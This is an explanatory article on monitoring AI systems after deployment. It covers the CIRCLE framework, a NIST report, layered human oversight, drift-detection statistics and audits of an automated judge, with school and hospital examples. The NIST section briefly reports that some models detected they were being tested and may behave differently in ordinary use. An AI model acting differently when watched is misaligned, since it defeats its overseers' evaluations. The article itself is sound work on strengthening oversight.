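# Monitoring AI systems in use with automated signals and human review

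## The monitoring cycle and the terms it uses

In hybrid monitoring of an artificial intelligence (AI) system, software records measurements of the system while it is in use, and people or institutions interpret them and decide what to do. Hospitals, schools, public agencies and AI companies all practise some version of it, but they share no settled method and often use different terms.

Developers test AI systems before release, mostly in controlled settings. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains why these tests cannot reproduce real use. The same model can give different outputs to the same input, and people use it in more ways than a test designer can anticipate. Some models have also detected that they were being tested, so they may behave differently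 in ordinary use.

Measuring the system after release closes part of that gap, and software can do it continuously. But the measurements don't show whether a change matters to the people it affects. Suppose a school district's logs show that teachers now send out 65% of the quizzes a chatbot drafts for them without editing them, up from 40% in the autumn. The quizzes may have improved, or the teachers may have stopped reading them. The logs would look the same in either case, so someone has to find out which happened.

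### CIRCLE and its continuous monitoring stage

*CIRCLE* (Schwartz, Westling and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for connecting the measurement to the judgement. It is written for people outside the "AI stack", the paper's term for the layers of software and infrastructure on which an AI system runs. A benchmark score is of limited help to a head teacher or hospital manager deciding whether to adopt a system.

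The paper sorts the effects of AI into three levels. Primary effects are a model's immediate outputs, which benchmarks measure. Secondary effects are the near-term consequences of those outputs in daily life, such as a change in who does what in an office. Over-reliance on a chatbot is a secondary effect because it develops over many exchanges, not from a single output. Tertiary effects accumulate over longer periods and include changes in productivity and return on investment or, in a school, changes in what pupils learn and how well teachers teach. A system can do well on primary effects and badly on the others. For example, every quiz a chatbot writes may be correct, while the teachers who use the quizzes slowly lose the habit of writing their own.

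CIRCLE stands for contextualize, identify, represent, compare, learn and extend. Evaluators first ask the people in a setting what they hope for and worry about, and turn each concern into a "construct", a named idea with a description of when it shows up and how much of it is acceptable (contextualize). They then choose methods and plan what evidence to collect (identify), and run trials with real users alongside automated tests on matching scenarios (represent). Next, they use scoring rubrics to relate the results to the constructs (compare), and write up the findings in a form that decision-makers can use (learn). Each stage produces a document that the next stage uses.

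Extend, the sixth stage, is continuous monitoring to detect falling performance, new risks and changes in how people use the system. Most of what it measures comes from the constructs of the first stage, so a district worried about over-reliance keeps measuring it, but Schwartz and colleagues add exploratory signals to catch changes that nobody predicted. They call the process hybrid because automated systems collect data such as usage patterns and learning outcomes, while people and institutions interpret the data in light of local goals and constraints and decide whether to correct the system, redesign it or update policy. They summarise the goal as a recurring cycle of "observe, interpret, diagnose, act". The findings then go back to the first stage, where evaluators can revise the constructs and measurements. Schwartz and colleagues also want the cycle to stop short of continuous surveillance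 of individuals, and they ask monitors to collect no more data than the purpose requires.

CIRCLE is a proposal, and the paper reports no test of it. Schwartz and colleagues work through a classroom case as an illustration, but they describe no district that ran the six stages and do not compare organisations that monitored this way with organisations that did not. They argue, reasonably, that the method should make evaluations more valid, for example because trials take place in settings close to everyday life. It is unknown whether a district that followed it would catch over-reliance any sooner than one that simply asked its teachers. Schwartz and colleagues concede that the work is slower and more expensive than running automated benchmarks, and that many teams could not sustain it alone.

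### Signals, baselines, thresholds, drift and labels

A *signal* is any recorded measurement of a system in use, such as an error rate, a complaint, or the rate at which people override the system's output. For a system that drafts quizzes, the share that teachers send out unedited is a signal.

A *baseline* is the level of a signal that monitors treat as normal and compare later values against. In the quiz example, it is the autumn's 40%. Choosing a baseline takes judgement. If autumn was the chatbot's first term, teachers may have been unusually wary of it, and the later 65% might be the normal level. Participants in the NIST workshops asked whether anyone had established a performance baseline at all.

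A *threshold* is a value, set in advance, at which a signal triggers review or action. The same participants asked for "deviation thresholds", meaning agreed distances from the baseline beyond which someone must look. Setting the value beforehand makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome number later, but setting it too low causes false alarms. If a district has 40 schools and ordinary variation puts one in twenty past the threshold each month, staff will investigate two schools a month unnecessarily and may soon stop taking the alarms seriously.

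*Drift* is a change over time in a system's inputs, or in the relation between inputs and correct outputs. If teachers begin to request quizzes in Spanish as well as English, the inputs have drifted. If the state rewrites its history curriculum, the requests may look the same, but a quiz that was right last year is now wrong. Statisticians have tests for telling drift from ordinary variation, but these do not cover every kind of change. One workshop participant spoke of "interpretive drift", in which users change their behaviour because of the system. This can happen even when the model and the requests it receives stay the same.

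A *label* is the correct answer or actual outcome for a case, against which monitors judge the system's output. For a quiz, it might be an experienced teacher's verdict on whether the questions cover the required material. Software can measure a change in inputs without labels, but finding out that the correct answers have changed requires them. After release, labels are often delayed, costly or entirely unavailable, according to a paper by Dolin and colleagues that Rao and colleagues quote. A good deal of monitoring therefore relies on substitutes such as the editing rate, which software can measure easily but which only hints at quality.

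### The four steps in a school district

Schwartz and colleagues name the four steps without defining each one, but their classroom example illustrates them. The concern is that teachers and students might defer to an educational chatbot instead of using their own judgement. The evaluators restate this as "changes in content review and deferring of decisions and judgments", which they can look for. One behaviour to watch is whether a teacher checks an AI-generated quiz against the required learning outcomes before using it. The evidence is the quizzes, students' chatbot transcripts and records of what the teacher did next.

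To *observe* is to collect that evidence regularly and compare it with a baseline. In the invented case above, the district's software does this and finds the jump to 65%.

To *interpret* is to ask whether the change matters where the system is used. A district that bought the chatbot to save teachers' time may welcome the number, but the same number is a problem for a district that promised parents a teacher would review everything, even if every quiz is good. The answer depends on what the district set out to do, which is why the whole first stage of CIRCLE is for establishing those goals.

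To *diagnose* is to find what caused the change. An update may have moved the "send" button above the text of the quiz. The school may have cut planning time, or hired teachers who never had the training. Or the quizzes may have improved enough that editing them was no longer worth the effort. Experienced teachers could check that last possibility by reading and labeling a sample of the unedited quizzes.

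To *act* is to choose a response that fits the cause. Corrective action restores the system's intended behaviour, as when a developer reverses a faulty update. A redesign changes the system or the workflow around it because the intended behaviour was inadequate. A policy change alters the rules on whether, where or for what purpose people use the system, and may retire it.

In a school system, these steps happen at several levels at once. Schwartz and colleagues list what monitoring should track at each of four levels but do not pair the levels with responses. The findings and responses in the table are illustrative examples.

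| Level | What monitoring follows, according to Schwartz and colleagues | A possible finding | A possible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| District | Compliance with policy, consistency across schools, equity between schools | Unedited quizzes are most common in schools with few experienced teachers | Policy change: no AI-drafted quizzes for graded work in any school without a reviewer |
| School | Leadership priorities, technical infrastructure, staff training | One school skipped the training on checking quizzes | Corrective action: hold the training |
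| Classroom | Curriculum, teaching strategies, classroom culture and demographics | The chatbot still drafts quizzes for last year's curriculum | Corrective action: replace its course materials |
| Individual | Motivation, engagement with tasks, digital literacy, trust in AI-supported decisions | Students copy the chatbot's answer before trying the problem | Redesign: the chatbot asks for the student's own attempt first |

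A signal can appear at one level and have its cause at another. For example, students may copy answers from a chatbot because their teacher sets homework that it can finish in a minute. Changing the homework would then do more good than changing the chatbot. A district that watched only its own totals would see copying rise on average but miss the cause, and it might ban the chatbot everywhere, including in classrooms where it works well.

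After acting, the district observes again to see whether the signal has moved. It has to interpret any change carefully, because once teachers know that the district counts edits, some will change only a comma before pressing send. Participants in the NIST workshops raised this problem as Goodhart's law, the observation that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control.

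### Checking single outputs and reviewing patterns

A teacher who notices and fixes a wrong answer in a quiz is also overseeing the chatbot, even though no one has compared anything with a baseline. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) separates this kind of checking from the review of patterns. Its framework came out of a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and philosophers at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany. The framework divides human oversight into at least three layers, and one of its examples is an AI tool that checks head CT scans for acute bleeding.

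In the *real-time* layer, a person checks individual outputs and can override them before they do harm. For example, a radiologist reads one patient's scan, sees that the tool is wrong and corrects the report. In the *systemic* layer, people look at many cases together over days or weeks. A clinical safety officer follows trends in missed bleeds and false alarms, and developers may recalibrate, retrain or redesign the tool. They may also change the task or how the department organises it. In the *compliance* layer, people enforce legal and contractual obligations. For example, a hospital's compliance officer orders retraining in response to patient reports. The boundary between compliance and systemic oversight is somewhat blurred. Gaube and colleagues define compliance oversight as monitoring in real time, yet patient reports arrive late and retraining is slow. The compliance officer's role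 in the example is distinct because it includes the power to oblige someone else to act.

A single decision can look fine even when the pattern across many decisions is bad. Nobody can tell from one scan whether the tool misses more bleeds in one group of patients than in another. The layers also depend on each other for information. If radiologists correct faulty reports without telling anyone, those patients get the right diagnosis, but the safety officer has no signal that the tool is getting worse. The framework therefore lets overseers in one layer flag problems to another and lets the same person hold more than one role.

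In every layer the overseers monitor, assess the risk, decide and intervene, in a loop much like the one in CIRCLE. The loop from Gaube and colleagues has a separate step for deciding but none for diagnosis. This suits the radiologist, who can override a wrong report without knowing why the tool went wrong, but someone who wants to repair the tool needs to know the cause. CIRCLE has no separate step for deciding, although in a hospital the decision may belong to a committee that had no part in the diagnosis. In the scan example, a radiology governance committee decides to limit the tool to certain patient groups, and a clinical lead then suspends it for the others and reports to the vendor.

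Gaube and colleagues also set out the conditions for the loop to work. Overseers need to have the relevant information, notice it, and interpret it correctly. They then need the authority and skill to intervene, and there has to be an intervention that is feasible in the circumstances. Gaube and colleagues accept that real-time oversight may not be feasible at all for systems made of many interacting AI agents.

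The evidence for the framework is thin in the same way as CIRCLE's. The paper turns the framework into a template and fills it in for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnostics. This was useful in the hiring case, where it showed that each of two designated overseers might have left the job to the other. But the paper defines effective oversight as oversight that reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, and filling in a template does not measure that reduction.

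### Where the cycle comes from

The monitoring loop is about a century old. In 1924 Walter Shewhart, an engineer in the Bell telephone system, drew the first control chart, a plot of measurements from a production line with limits on either side. A point outside the limits was a reason to look for a cause. The statistician W. Edwards Deming took Shewhart's ideas to Japanese industry in 1950, and his teaching led to the cycle that managers call plan, do, check, act. Software engineers developed a similar cycle through DevOps, which combines writing software with running it and automates the testing in between. Rao and colleagues date the field's move towards DevOps to around 2008, and describe how MLOps later extended automated monitoring to machine-learning models. They add that these tools cover only a small part of what advanced AI systems require. No school district has an agreed specification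 for how far a teacher should rely on a chatbot, as a factory has for the width of a bolt, so AI monitoring needs much more interpretation than Shewhart's charts did.

### What practitioners told NIST

The NIST report, from the agency's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the broadest recent survey of what people who monitor AI systems find difficult. NIST's *New Report*, the announcement released with it on 9 March 2026, describes AI monitoring as a "vast and fragmented space".

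Rao and colleagues define monitoring broadly, as any measurement of a system after it is in at least partial operation. This includes tracking, evaluation and data collection, and the measurement need not be continuous. The definition excludes studies of society or the economy at large. Because it covers only measurement, only the first of CIRCLE's four steps clearly falls under it.

The report sorts monitoring into six categories:

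- Functionality: does the system continue to work as intended?
- Operational: does its infrastructure deliver a consistent service?
- Human factors: how do people and the system interact, and are the outputs transparent and of high quality?
- Security: where is the system open to attack or misuse?
- Compliance: does it follow the relevant laws, standards and guidelines?
- Large-scale impacts: does it promote human flourishing?

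Teachers' over-reliance on a chatbot would fall under human factors, and a resulting decline in what students learn might count as a large-scale impact. The paper acknowledges that the categories overlap.

The report draws on a literature review and three online workshops held in April and May 2025. One workshop had 33 experts from federal agencies, another had 26 from universities, civil society and industry, and the largest had 157 members of NIST's AI consortium. These figures add up to 216, although the report gives a total of over 250. The review started with 23 papers and grew to 87 through citations and participants' suggestions. The first draft of the categories was based partly on output from three language models prompted with the papers' abstracts. Two reviewers then sorted the workshop statements by theme. Nobody recorded the sessions, so the quotations come from notes and are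 only nearly verbatim.

A study of this design is good at identifying the problems practitioners run into. It cannot establish how common each problem is, because the participants were invited experts and consortium members and the tallies count remarks, not organisations. Human factors took up a larger share of the workshop remarks than of the literature, while the reverse was true of security. The authors suggest that researchers may be neglecting human factors.

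Many of the difficulties concern observation. Participants lacked good labels, struggled to detect drift, and had logs scattered across their infrastructure. One said that pop-up surveys tend to get no answers, or answers only from unhappy users. Others mentioned the "streetlight effect", the habit of searching wherever data is plentiful.

One participant also complained that it was unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected". Others asked who is responsible for putting incidents right and who has the power to act on a finding. An organisation in that position can collect many signals without having a monitoring cycle, because nothing connects observing to acting.

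NIST has since taken up part of this. On 2 November 2026 it announced a report on a May workshop about AI incidents, which had more than 400 participants. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) uses "SI", for super intelligence, the Trump administration's name for AI. The agency intends to update its guidance on responding to cybersecurity incidents. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, one part would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems, and a possible second part would cover misuse, malfunction and unintended actions that may cause harm. The planned guidance concerns incidents, and a slow rise in unedited quizzes would probably not qualify as one. A district that noticed such a rise would still have to work out its own response.

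Participants in the 2025 workshops also left open how to balance automated monitoring with monitoring that humans validate. Human review is expensive, and participants doubted that it could keep pace as systems gain users. By May 2026, MeriTalk was also reporting warnings that automated attacks and agent failures may unfold faster than people can respond. An automated judge, a model that scores another system's outputs in place of a human reader, could reduce the need for human review. Participants asked how such a judge should work alongside human annotation, a question that Rao and colleagues record but do not answer. Even if a model did all the scoring, people would still need to label some outputs to measure how often the judge is wrong.

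## Detecting change: statistical theory and tests on past data

Any signal varies from week to week. A system with a true error rate of 5% might make 8 errors in 200 cases one week and 13 the next, even if nothing about it has changed. Monitoring software needs a rule for telling this ordinary variation from a real change. A more sensitive rule misses fewer real changes but raises more false alarms, so whoever sets the threshold has to decide how many of each to accept. They also have to know what kind of change they are looking for.

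### What can change, and what software can see

Statisticians write X for a system's inputs, Y for the label, and P for how often each value occurs. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025), a review of methods for detecting and correcting failing medical AI, sorts changes in the data as follows. The last column is an inference from these definitions.

| What changes | Technical name | What stays the same | Example | Visible without labels? |
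|---|---|---|---|---|
| The inputs, P(X) | Covariate shift | P(Y given X) | A model trained on elderly patients now serves younger ones | Yes |
| The frequency of outcomes, P(Y) | Label shift | P(X given Y) | An outbreak makes a disease more common | Partly, through the model's outputs |
| The relation between the two, P(Y given X) | Concept drift | P(X) | New guidelines change the diagnosis for the same findings | No |

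To detect a change in inputs, software compares recent cases with a reference set from the baseline period. For a single number such as age, it can use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the two sets. For categories, such as hospital units, it can use a chi-square test. An X-ray has thousands of pixels, so software usually condenses each image into a shorter list of numbers and measures the distance between the two sets of lists. One widely used distance is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD).

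To judge whether a distance is large, the software can pool the two sets and split the pool at random hundreds of times. The p-value is roughly the share of random splits that give a distance at least as large as the one between the original sets. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as a detection, so when nothing has changed, about one test in twenty will indicate a change.

When an outcome becomes more or less common, the system's outputs usually change too. Suppose a model flags 80% of patients who have a disease and 10% of those who do not. If 10% of patients have the disease, the model flags 17% of all patients, 8% correctly and 9% wrongly. If the flagged share then rises to 24%, the disease has probably become twice as common, because 0.8 × 20% + 0.1 × 80% = 24%. Black box shift estimation uses this logic to estimate the change from unlabelled data (Dolin, Li and colleagues,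 2025, *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*). It works only if the 80% and 10% rates have stayed the same. A new scanner that causes more false positives could also raise the flagged share to 24%, and the method would then wrongly estimate that the disease had become more common.

A change in the relation between inputs and outcomes, like the rewritten history curriculum in the school example, may not show up in the inputs or the outputs, so detecting it requires new labels.

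Real events often combine several changes. COVID-19 changed who came to hospital, how many of them had pneumonia, and what a cough and a fever were likely to mean. When changes coincide, Dolin and colleagues suggest looking at labelled cases within each outcome group, such as patients with the disease and patients without it. If only the frequency of the disease has changed, patients in each group look as they did before. The check needs enough labelled cases in every group.

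### How calibration can worsen while ranking stays good

Even with labels, how well a system appears to perform depends on the measure used. The usual measure of ranking is the AUROC, also called the c-statistic. It is the chance that a randomly chosen case with the outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen case without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Because the AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, it would stay the same if a programming error halved every predicted risk, even though the model would lose its calibration.

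The same thing can happen gradually as the outcome becomes less common. Suppose a disease declines from 10% of patients to 5%, while sick and healthy patients each look as they did before. By Bayes' rule, the correct odds for every patient shrink by the same factor, (5/95) ÷ (10/90), or about 0.47. If the model gives a patient a 20% risk, which is odds of 0.25, the correct odds are now about 0.12, a risk of about 11%. The order of patients by risk doesn't change, so the model ranks them as well as before, but it overstates every risk.

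*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes how EuroSCORE, which predicts a patient's risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery, performed on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland from 2001 to 2011. At the start, its average prediction was 5.6% and 4.1% of patients died. By the end, the average prediction had risen to 7.6% while the death rate had fallen to 2.8%. The AUROC varied between 0.79 and 0.85 with no systematic decline. Patients had become older, and surgeons may have grown more willing to operate on risky cases as anaesthesia and aftercare improved.

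Researchers built kidney-injury models on 2003 admissions to US Veterans Affairs hospitals and followed them until 2012, as the injury rate fell from 7.7% to 6.2%. The AUROC stayed near 0.75, but every model, from simple regressions to neural networks, increasingly overestimated the risk. According to El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues' review of 18 studies, *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (2026), a 2022 study by Chi and colleagues also found that calibration could deteriorate while ranking remained relatively stable. Chi and colleagues linked the deterioration to changes in the outcome rate, the mix of patients and the relation between predictors and outcomes.

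How much this matters depends on how people use the scores. A clinic that phones its 50 highest-risk patients each week needs only an accurate ranking. But if doctors offer a biopsy to everyone whose predicted cancer risk is above 10%, a model that overstates risk will lead to many unnecessary biopsies, as Van Calster and colleagues point out.

Software can monitor calibration directly once outcomes are known. Davis, Greevy and colleagues built a detector that continually updates a calibration curve and checks a sliding window of recent cases for growing error. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*, a 2022 study of COVID-19 patients in New York City, used a simpler design. Its software checked calibration over a window of 2,000 patients, moved the window forward 500 patients at a time, and updated the models when the error passed a threshold.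 The updated models always outperformed the originals. But the models predicted survival to 28 days, so a surviving patient's outcome wasn't known until four weeks after the prediction.

### False alarms and missed changes

Suppose a hospital tracks 20 independent metrics and tests each one every week at the 5% level. If nothing has changed, the chance of no alarms in a given week is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. The other 64% of weeks have at least one false alarm, and the expected total for a year is 20 × 52 × 0.05 = 52. Real metrics are often correlated. For example, an error rate and an override rate tend to rise and fall together. Correlation concentrates the false alarms in fewer weeks but does not reduce the expected total.

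A Shewhart control chart conventionally has limits three standard errors above and below the baseline. The standard error is the typical size of the random variation in a measurement. A normally distributed metric falls outside these limits 0.27% of the time, so the same 20 metrics would give about 3 false alarms a year.

The wider limits make real changes harder to catch. For a system with a 5% baseline error rate and 200 labelled cases a week, the standard error is √(0.05 × 0.95 / 200), or 1.54 percentage points, which puts the upper limit at about 9.6%. If the true error rate rises to 8%, the system will make an average of 16 errors a week, but it takes 20 to cross the limit, which happens in only about one week in five. The hospital would wait an average of five to six weeks for an alarm, while the system made 60% more errors than before.

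Labelling more cases would help. With 800 labelled cases a week, the limit drops to 7.3%, and if the true rate is 8%, the observed rate exceeds the limit in about three weeks out of four. But staff may not have time to check that many cases, and small hospitals may not have that many to check.

### Cumulative sums

A control chart of this kind treats every week separately, so a run of five bad weeks counts for no more than one. The cumulative-sum rule, often called CUSUM, adds the excesses together:

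S_t = max(0, S_{t-1} + x_t − μ0 − k), with an alarm when S_t > h

Here x_t is this week's value, μ0 is the baseline, and h is the threshold. Subtracting the allowance k every week keeps small random excesses from adding up. The running total S_t starts at zero and never falls below it, so a long good spell cannot hide a later decline.

A common choice for k is half the rise that the monitor wants to catch. For a rise from 5% to 8%, k is 1.5 percentage points. With h set at 4 points, a run of five weeks might go like this:

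| Week | Error rate, x_t | x_t − μ0 − k | Running total, S_t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5% | −1.0 | 0 |
| 2 | 8.0% | +1.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 7.5% | +1.0 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 6.0% | −0.5 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 9.0% | +2.5 | 4.5 (alarm) |

None of these weeks reaches the control chart's 9.6% limit. With 200 cases a week, this rule catches a rise to 8% in about three and a half weeks on average, and it gives false alarms no more often than the chart's upper limit does. It is poor at detecting small, permanent rises. If the error rate settles at 6%, below μ0 + k (6.5%), the total keeps falling back to zero.

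### Tests that stay valid under repeated looks

Another problem arises when software adds each week's cases to one growing dataset and repeats the test. An ordinary test at the 5% level limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% only if it is run once. If the software runs the test ten times at even intervals and raises an alarm at the first p-value below 0.05, the chance of a false alarm is about 19%. If the testing continues indefinitely, a false alarm is eventually certain.

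An "anytime-valid" test keeps the chance of a false alarm to at most 5%, however often anyone looks. One way to build it is to imagine a gambler who starts with £1 and bets that the error rate has risen from 5% to 8%. Each error multiplies the gambler's money by 0.08/0.05, or 1.6, and each correct output multiplies it by 0.92/0.95, or about 0.968. If the true error rate is still 5%, the average multiplier is 0.05 × 1.6 + 0.95 × 0.968 = 1, so the game is fair. A theorem called Ville's inequality shows that the chance of ever reaching £20 in such a game is at most one in twenty. The software can therefore check the gambler's money after every case and raise an alarm at £20. A week with 16 errors in 200 cases multiplies the money by about five, so two such weeks are enough to raise the alarm.

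The guarantee makes a change slower to detect if it comes after a long ordinary period. An ordinary week with 10 errors cuts the money to about a quarter of what it was. After a year of ordinary weeks, so little would remain that the error rate would have to stay at 8% for about 47 weeks before the alarm. One remedy is to start new bets at intervals. Another is the zero floor in the cumulative-sum rule, but it gives up the lifetime guarantee, so a cumulative sum that runs for long enough will eventually raise a false alarm.

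For hospitals that watch many metrics at once, Dolin and colleagues point to anytime-valid methods that control the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. Controlling this rate is often more useful than fixing the error rate of each test, because it relates to the alarms that staff have to investigate.

### Separate tests for changed data and lost performance

Dolin and colleagues argue that monitoring in medicine falls well short of this theory. They cite a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after release. Checks are often manual and sporadic, and by the time clinicians notice a decline, it may have done significant harm.

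Their position paper proposes two separate kinds of test. The first starts from the hypothesis that the data have the same distribution as before release, and looks for evidence against it. The second concerns performance. If M0 is the model's score before release and M1 its score afterwards, the starting hypothesis is:

M0 − M1 ≤ τ

The tolerance τ is the largest drop in performance that users would accept, and they set it in advance on clinical grounds. Suppose a model was 90% accurate and its users would tolerate a drop of 3 points. A fall to 88% is acceptable, even if the hospital has enough cases to be certain the fall is real. A test of whether the data have changed has no such tolerance, so with enough cases it will detect trivial changes.

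Another version marks each prediction as right or wrong and tests whether the pattern of errors across patients has changed. This can reveal that a model has become worse for one group and better for another, even if its average accuracy has stayed the same.

In the proposed workflow, a detected change in the data triggers the performance test, and a loss of performance triggers a search for the affected patients. If the first step needs only inputs, fewer cases have to be labeled. But a check that uses only inputs would miss a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes, and nobody would then collect the labels that could expose it. The paper's test for that kind of change requires labels, so a hospital that adopted the workflow would still have to label some cases routinely. Dolin and colleagues leave other problems open, including how to find affected subgroups and how to detect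 slow declines with little data. Their framework does not yet cover generative systems such as chatbots.

### Tests on hospital records

Researchers have tested detectors on past records, where they know what happened next. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) used 239,235 chest X-rays from a three-site hospital system in Mississauga, Canada, taken before and after COVID-19 arrived. They tracked the AUROC of a model that classified the images for 14 conditions, and also ran detectors that needed no labels. One compared condensed versions of the images, another compared the model's outputs, and a third combined the two.

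The AUROC barely changed during the first wave of COVID-19, but the combined detector picked up the change in the data after a delay. Kore and colleagues rightly conclude that performance is a poor proxy for data drift, but a stable AUROC may also mean that the model was still working well. Averages can also hide problems. When the researchers artificially changed the share of patients from different hospital sites, overall scores changed by less than 3%, while scores for individual conditions were more likely to change.

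The detectors were also more sensitive to some changes than others. They detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but detected an increase in patients over 65 only when it reached 30%. Kore and colleagues could not explain the difference. Sample size also had a large effect. When they increased the proportion of men, the p-value never fell below 0.1 with samples of 500 images, and with samples of 4,000 it fell below 0.05 only after a 40% increase. A small clinic might need months to take 4,000 X-rays. Kore and colleagues also did not correct the p-values for multiple comparisons, so the false-alarm arithmetic above applies to them.

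Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment*, asked whether detected changes came with worse predictions. They used records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals from 2010 to 2020. Their model predicted whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks, and their detector compared the distribution of the model's outputs between groups or periods. It found differences between age groups, between academic and community hospitals, and between patients admitted from different places. It also detected changes at one hospital in the number of tests for BNP, a marker of heart failure, and D-dimer, a marker of blood clots.

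It found no shift when two hospitals moved to a more sensitive troponin test, which doctors use to diagnose heart attacks. Whether it found a shift during the pandemic depended on the time window. It found none for the period as a whole, but a 14-day rolling window showed one in April 2020, during the first wave.

Some of the detected changes accompanied worse predictions, and the losses were larger for some patient groups than others. The AUROC fell by 0.26 for patients with diseases of the nervous system when BNP testing changed, and by 0.11 for cancer patients when D-dimer testing changed. An average over all patients would have made both drops look smaller.

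The researchers then simulated updating the model whenever the detector found a shift. During the pandemic, this worked better than leaving the model unchanged, with a reported gain in AUROC of 0.44. Since AUROC cannot exceed 1, a gain that large means the unchanged model scored 0.56 or less, close to guessing. That is hard to reconcile with the model's scores of around 0.8 for most groups of diseases, so the improvement is more credible than its reported size. The best settings included a p-value threshold of 0.01 and samples of 1,000 hospital stays, but Subasri and colleagues warn that other hospitals would have to find their own.

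No doctor in either study acted on an alarm. El Arab and colleagues classify both as methodological studies, which can indicate which signals may matter and how to design surveillance but cannot establish that it works in live care. Past records also don't show what would have happened if staff had responded to the model, and such responses can create a feedback effect that distorts later labels.

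### Newer methods, and the gap between change and harm

*Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026) describes several newer methods that try to estimate performance itself without labels. Amoukou and colleagues train a second model to estimate which predictions are probably wrong, then monitor the share of suspected errors with a sequential test that limits false alarms. WATCH uses a test related to the gambler's test to adapt to changes and give more information about their cause. Flühmann and colleagues estimate a chest X-ray model's full table of correct and incorrect classifications without labels. All these estimates depend on a proxy, such as the model's confidence, and they go wrong if the errors change while the proxy does not.

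Badea and colleagues tested whether an alarm means that a model has got worse. They used two public chest X-ray models and altered 2,000 test images in 30 ways, for example by blurring them, adding noise or rotating them. One monitor tracked a condensed version of the models' internal representation, the list of numbers that a model computes from an image before producing its final scores. Another tracked the scores for five conditions.

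The most telling experiment changed the models' internal numbers only in directions that don't affect the final layer's output. Every output stayed the same to within about 4 parts in 100 trillion, so the models' performance could not have suffered. The internal monitor still raised an alarm in all six versions of the experiment, while the output monitor never did. Both monitors were technically correct, since the internal numbers had changed and the outputs had not.

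Across the 30 image alterations, the internal monitor raised an alarm 97% of the time and the output monitor 52%. Badea and colleagues measured damage mainly with the Brier score, the average squared gap between predicted probabilities and actual outcomes. The size of the change in the model's average probabilities predicted this damage best, with a typical error less than half that of a guess based on the average damage from other alterations. Although the internal monitor raised more alarms, the internal signals did no better than that guess. When the researchers instead measured damage by loss of AUROC, an internal signal predicted it best. The right monitor for a hospital may therefore depend on whether it is more concerned about calibration or ranking.

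In 22 of the 60 combinations of model and alteration, the alteration even reduced one measure of calibration error. The evidence is limited because the alterations were artificial and the two main models had AUROCs of 0.733 and 0.714, below the minimum of 0.75 that the researchers had set. A further experiment with two better models again produced internal alarms when the outputs had not changed.

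"Harm" in that study means a worse score, which does not necessarily mean that a patient was injured. A bad score can also have an innocent explanation. In *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022) followed a model at Vanderbilt University Medical Center that predicts suicidal thoughts and suicide attempts. They tracked the number of flagged patients that staff would need to screen to find one true case. The monthly median was 19 in the first year and jumped to 136 in February 2021, which would have raised an alarm under any of the rules above. The hospital had begun to use the model on a much broader group of patients, and the figure for the original group was still only 22. The signal does not measure what screening costs or what it can prevent, so it cannot show whether screening 136 people to find one at risk is worthwhile.

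A second Vanderbilt model predicts whether patients will return to hospital within 30 days. In the last year of monitoring, actual readmissions seemed to be falling relative to the model's predictions. That could mean the model was losing its calibration or the hospital was getting better at keeping people well.

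## Combining automated scoring with a human-checked sample

Labelling a chatbot's output means reading its conversations, and nobody can read 100,000 of them a week. Dolin and colleagues suggest research on surrogate labels as one way to make up for a shortage of human labels. An automated judge can produce surrogate labels for every conversation, but its errors rarely cancel out. Reviewers can label a fairly small number of conversations to measure those errors and correct the judge's total.

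### An audit of 100,000 conversations

Suppose an automated judge checks 100,000 conversations for unsafe advice from a chatbot and flags 6,000. Staff read 300 randomly chosen flagged conversations and confirm a problem in 120. They also read 700 randomly chosen conversations from the 94,000 it did not flag and find a problem in 7.

| Group | Conversations | Read by staff | Problems found | Rate | Estimated problems |
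|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 6,000 | 300 | 120 | 40% | 2,400 |
| Not flagged | 94,000 | 700 | 7 | 1% | 940 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,000 | 127 | | 3,340 |

The estimate is 3,340 unsafe conversations, or 3.3% of the total, which is a little more than half of the 6% that the judge flagged. The judge's figure is too high because harmless conversations outnumber unsafe ones by 29 to 1. The judge wrongly flags only 3.7% of the harmless conversations, but that produces 3,600 false alarms, while it misses 940 unsafe conversations.

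To get a margin of error, take each group's share of all conversations, square it, and multiply by p(1 − p)/n, where p is the rate that staff found and n is the number they read:

0.06² × (0.4 × 0.6)/300 + 0.94² × (0.01 × 0.99)/700 = 0.0000154

The square root is 0.39 percentage points, and 1.96 times that gives a 95% interval of about 2.6% to 4.1%.

About 28% of the estimated problems (940 of 3,340) are in conversations that the judge did not flag. A company that reviewed only flagged conversations would miss all of them. The 940 is a rough estimate, since 7 problems in 700 conversations is compatible with a true rate from 0.4% to 2.1%, or roughly 400 to 1,900 missed problems. Four-fifths of the uncertainty in the total comes from the unflagged conversations.

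### Prediction-powered inference

The general method is prediction-powered inference, or PPI, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced in a paper of that name. They wanted scientists to be able to use machine-learning predictions, for example of protein structures, without inheriting the predictions' errors. For an average or a rate, the estimate is:

θ = (1/N) Σ f(X̃_i) − (1/n) Σ (f(X_j) − Y_j)

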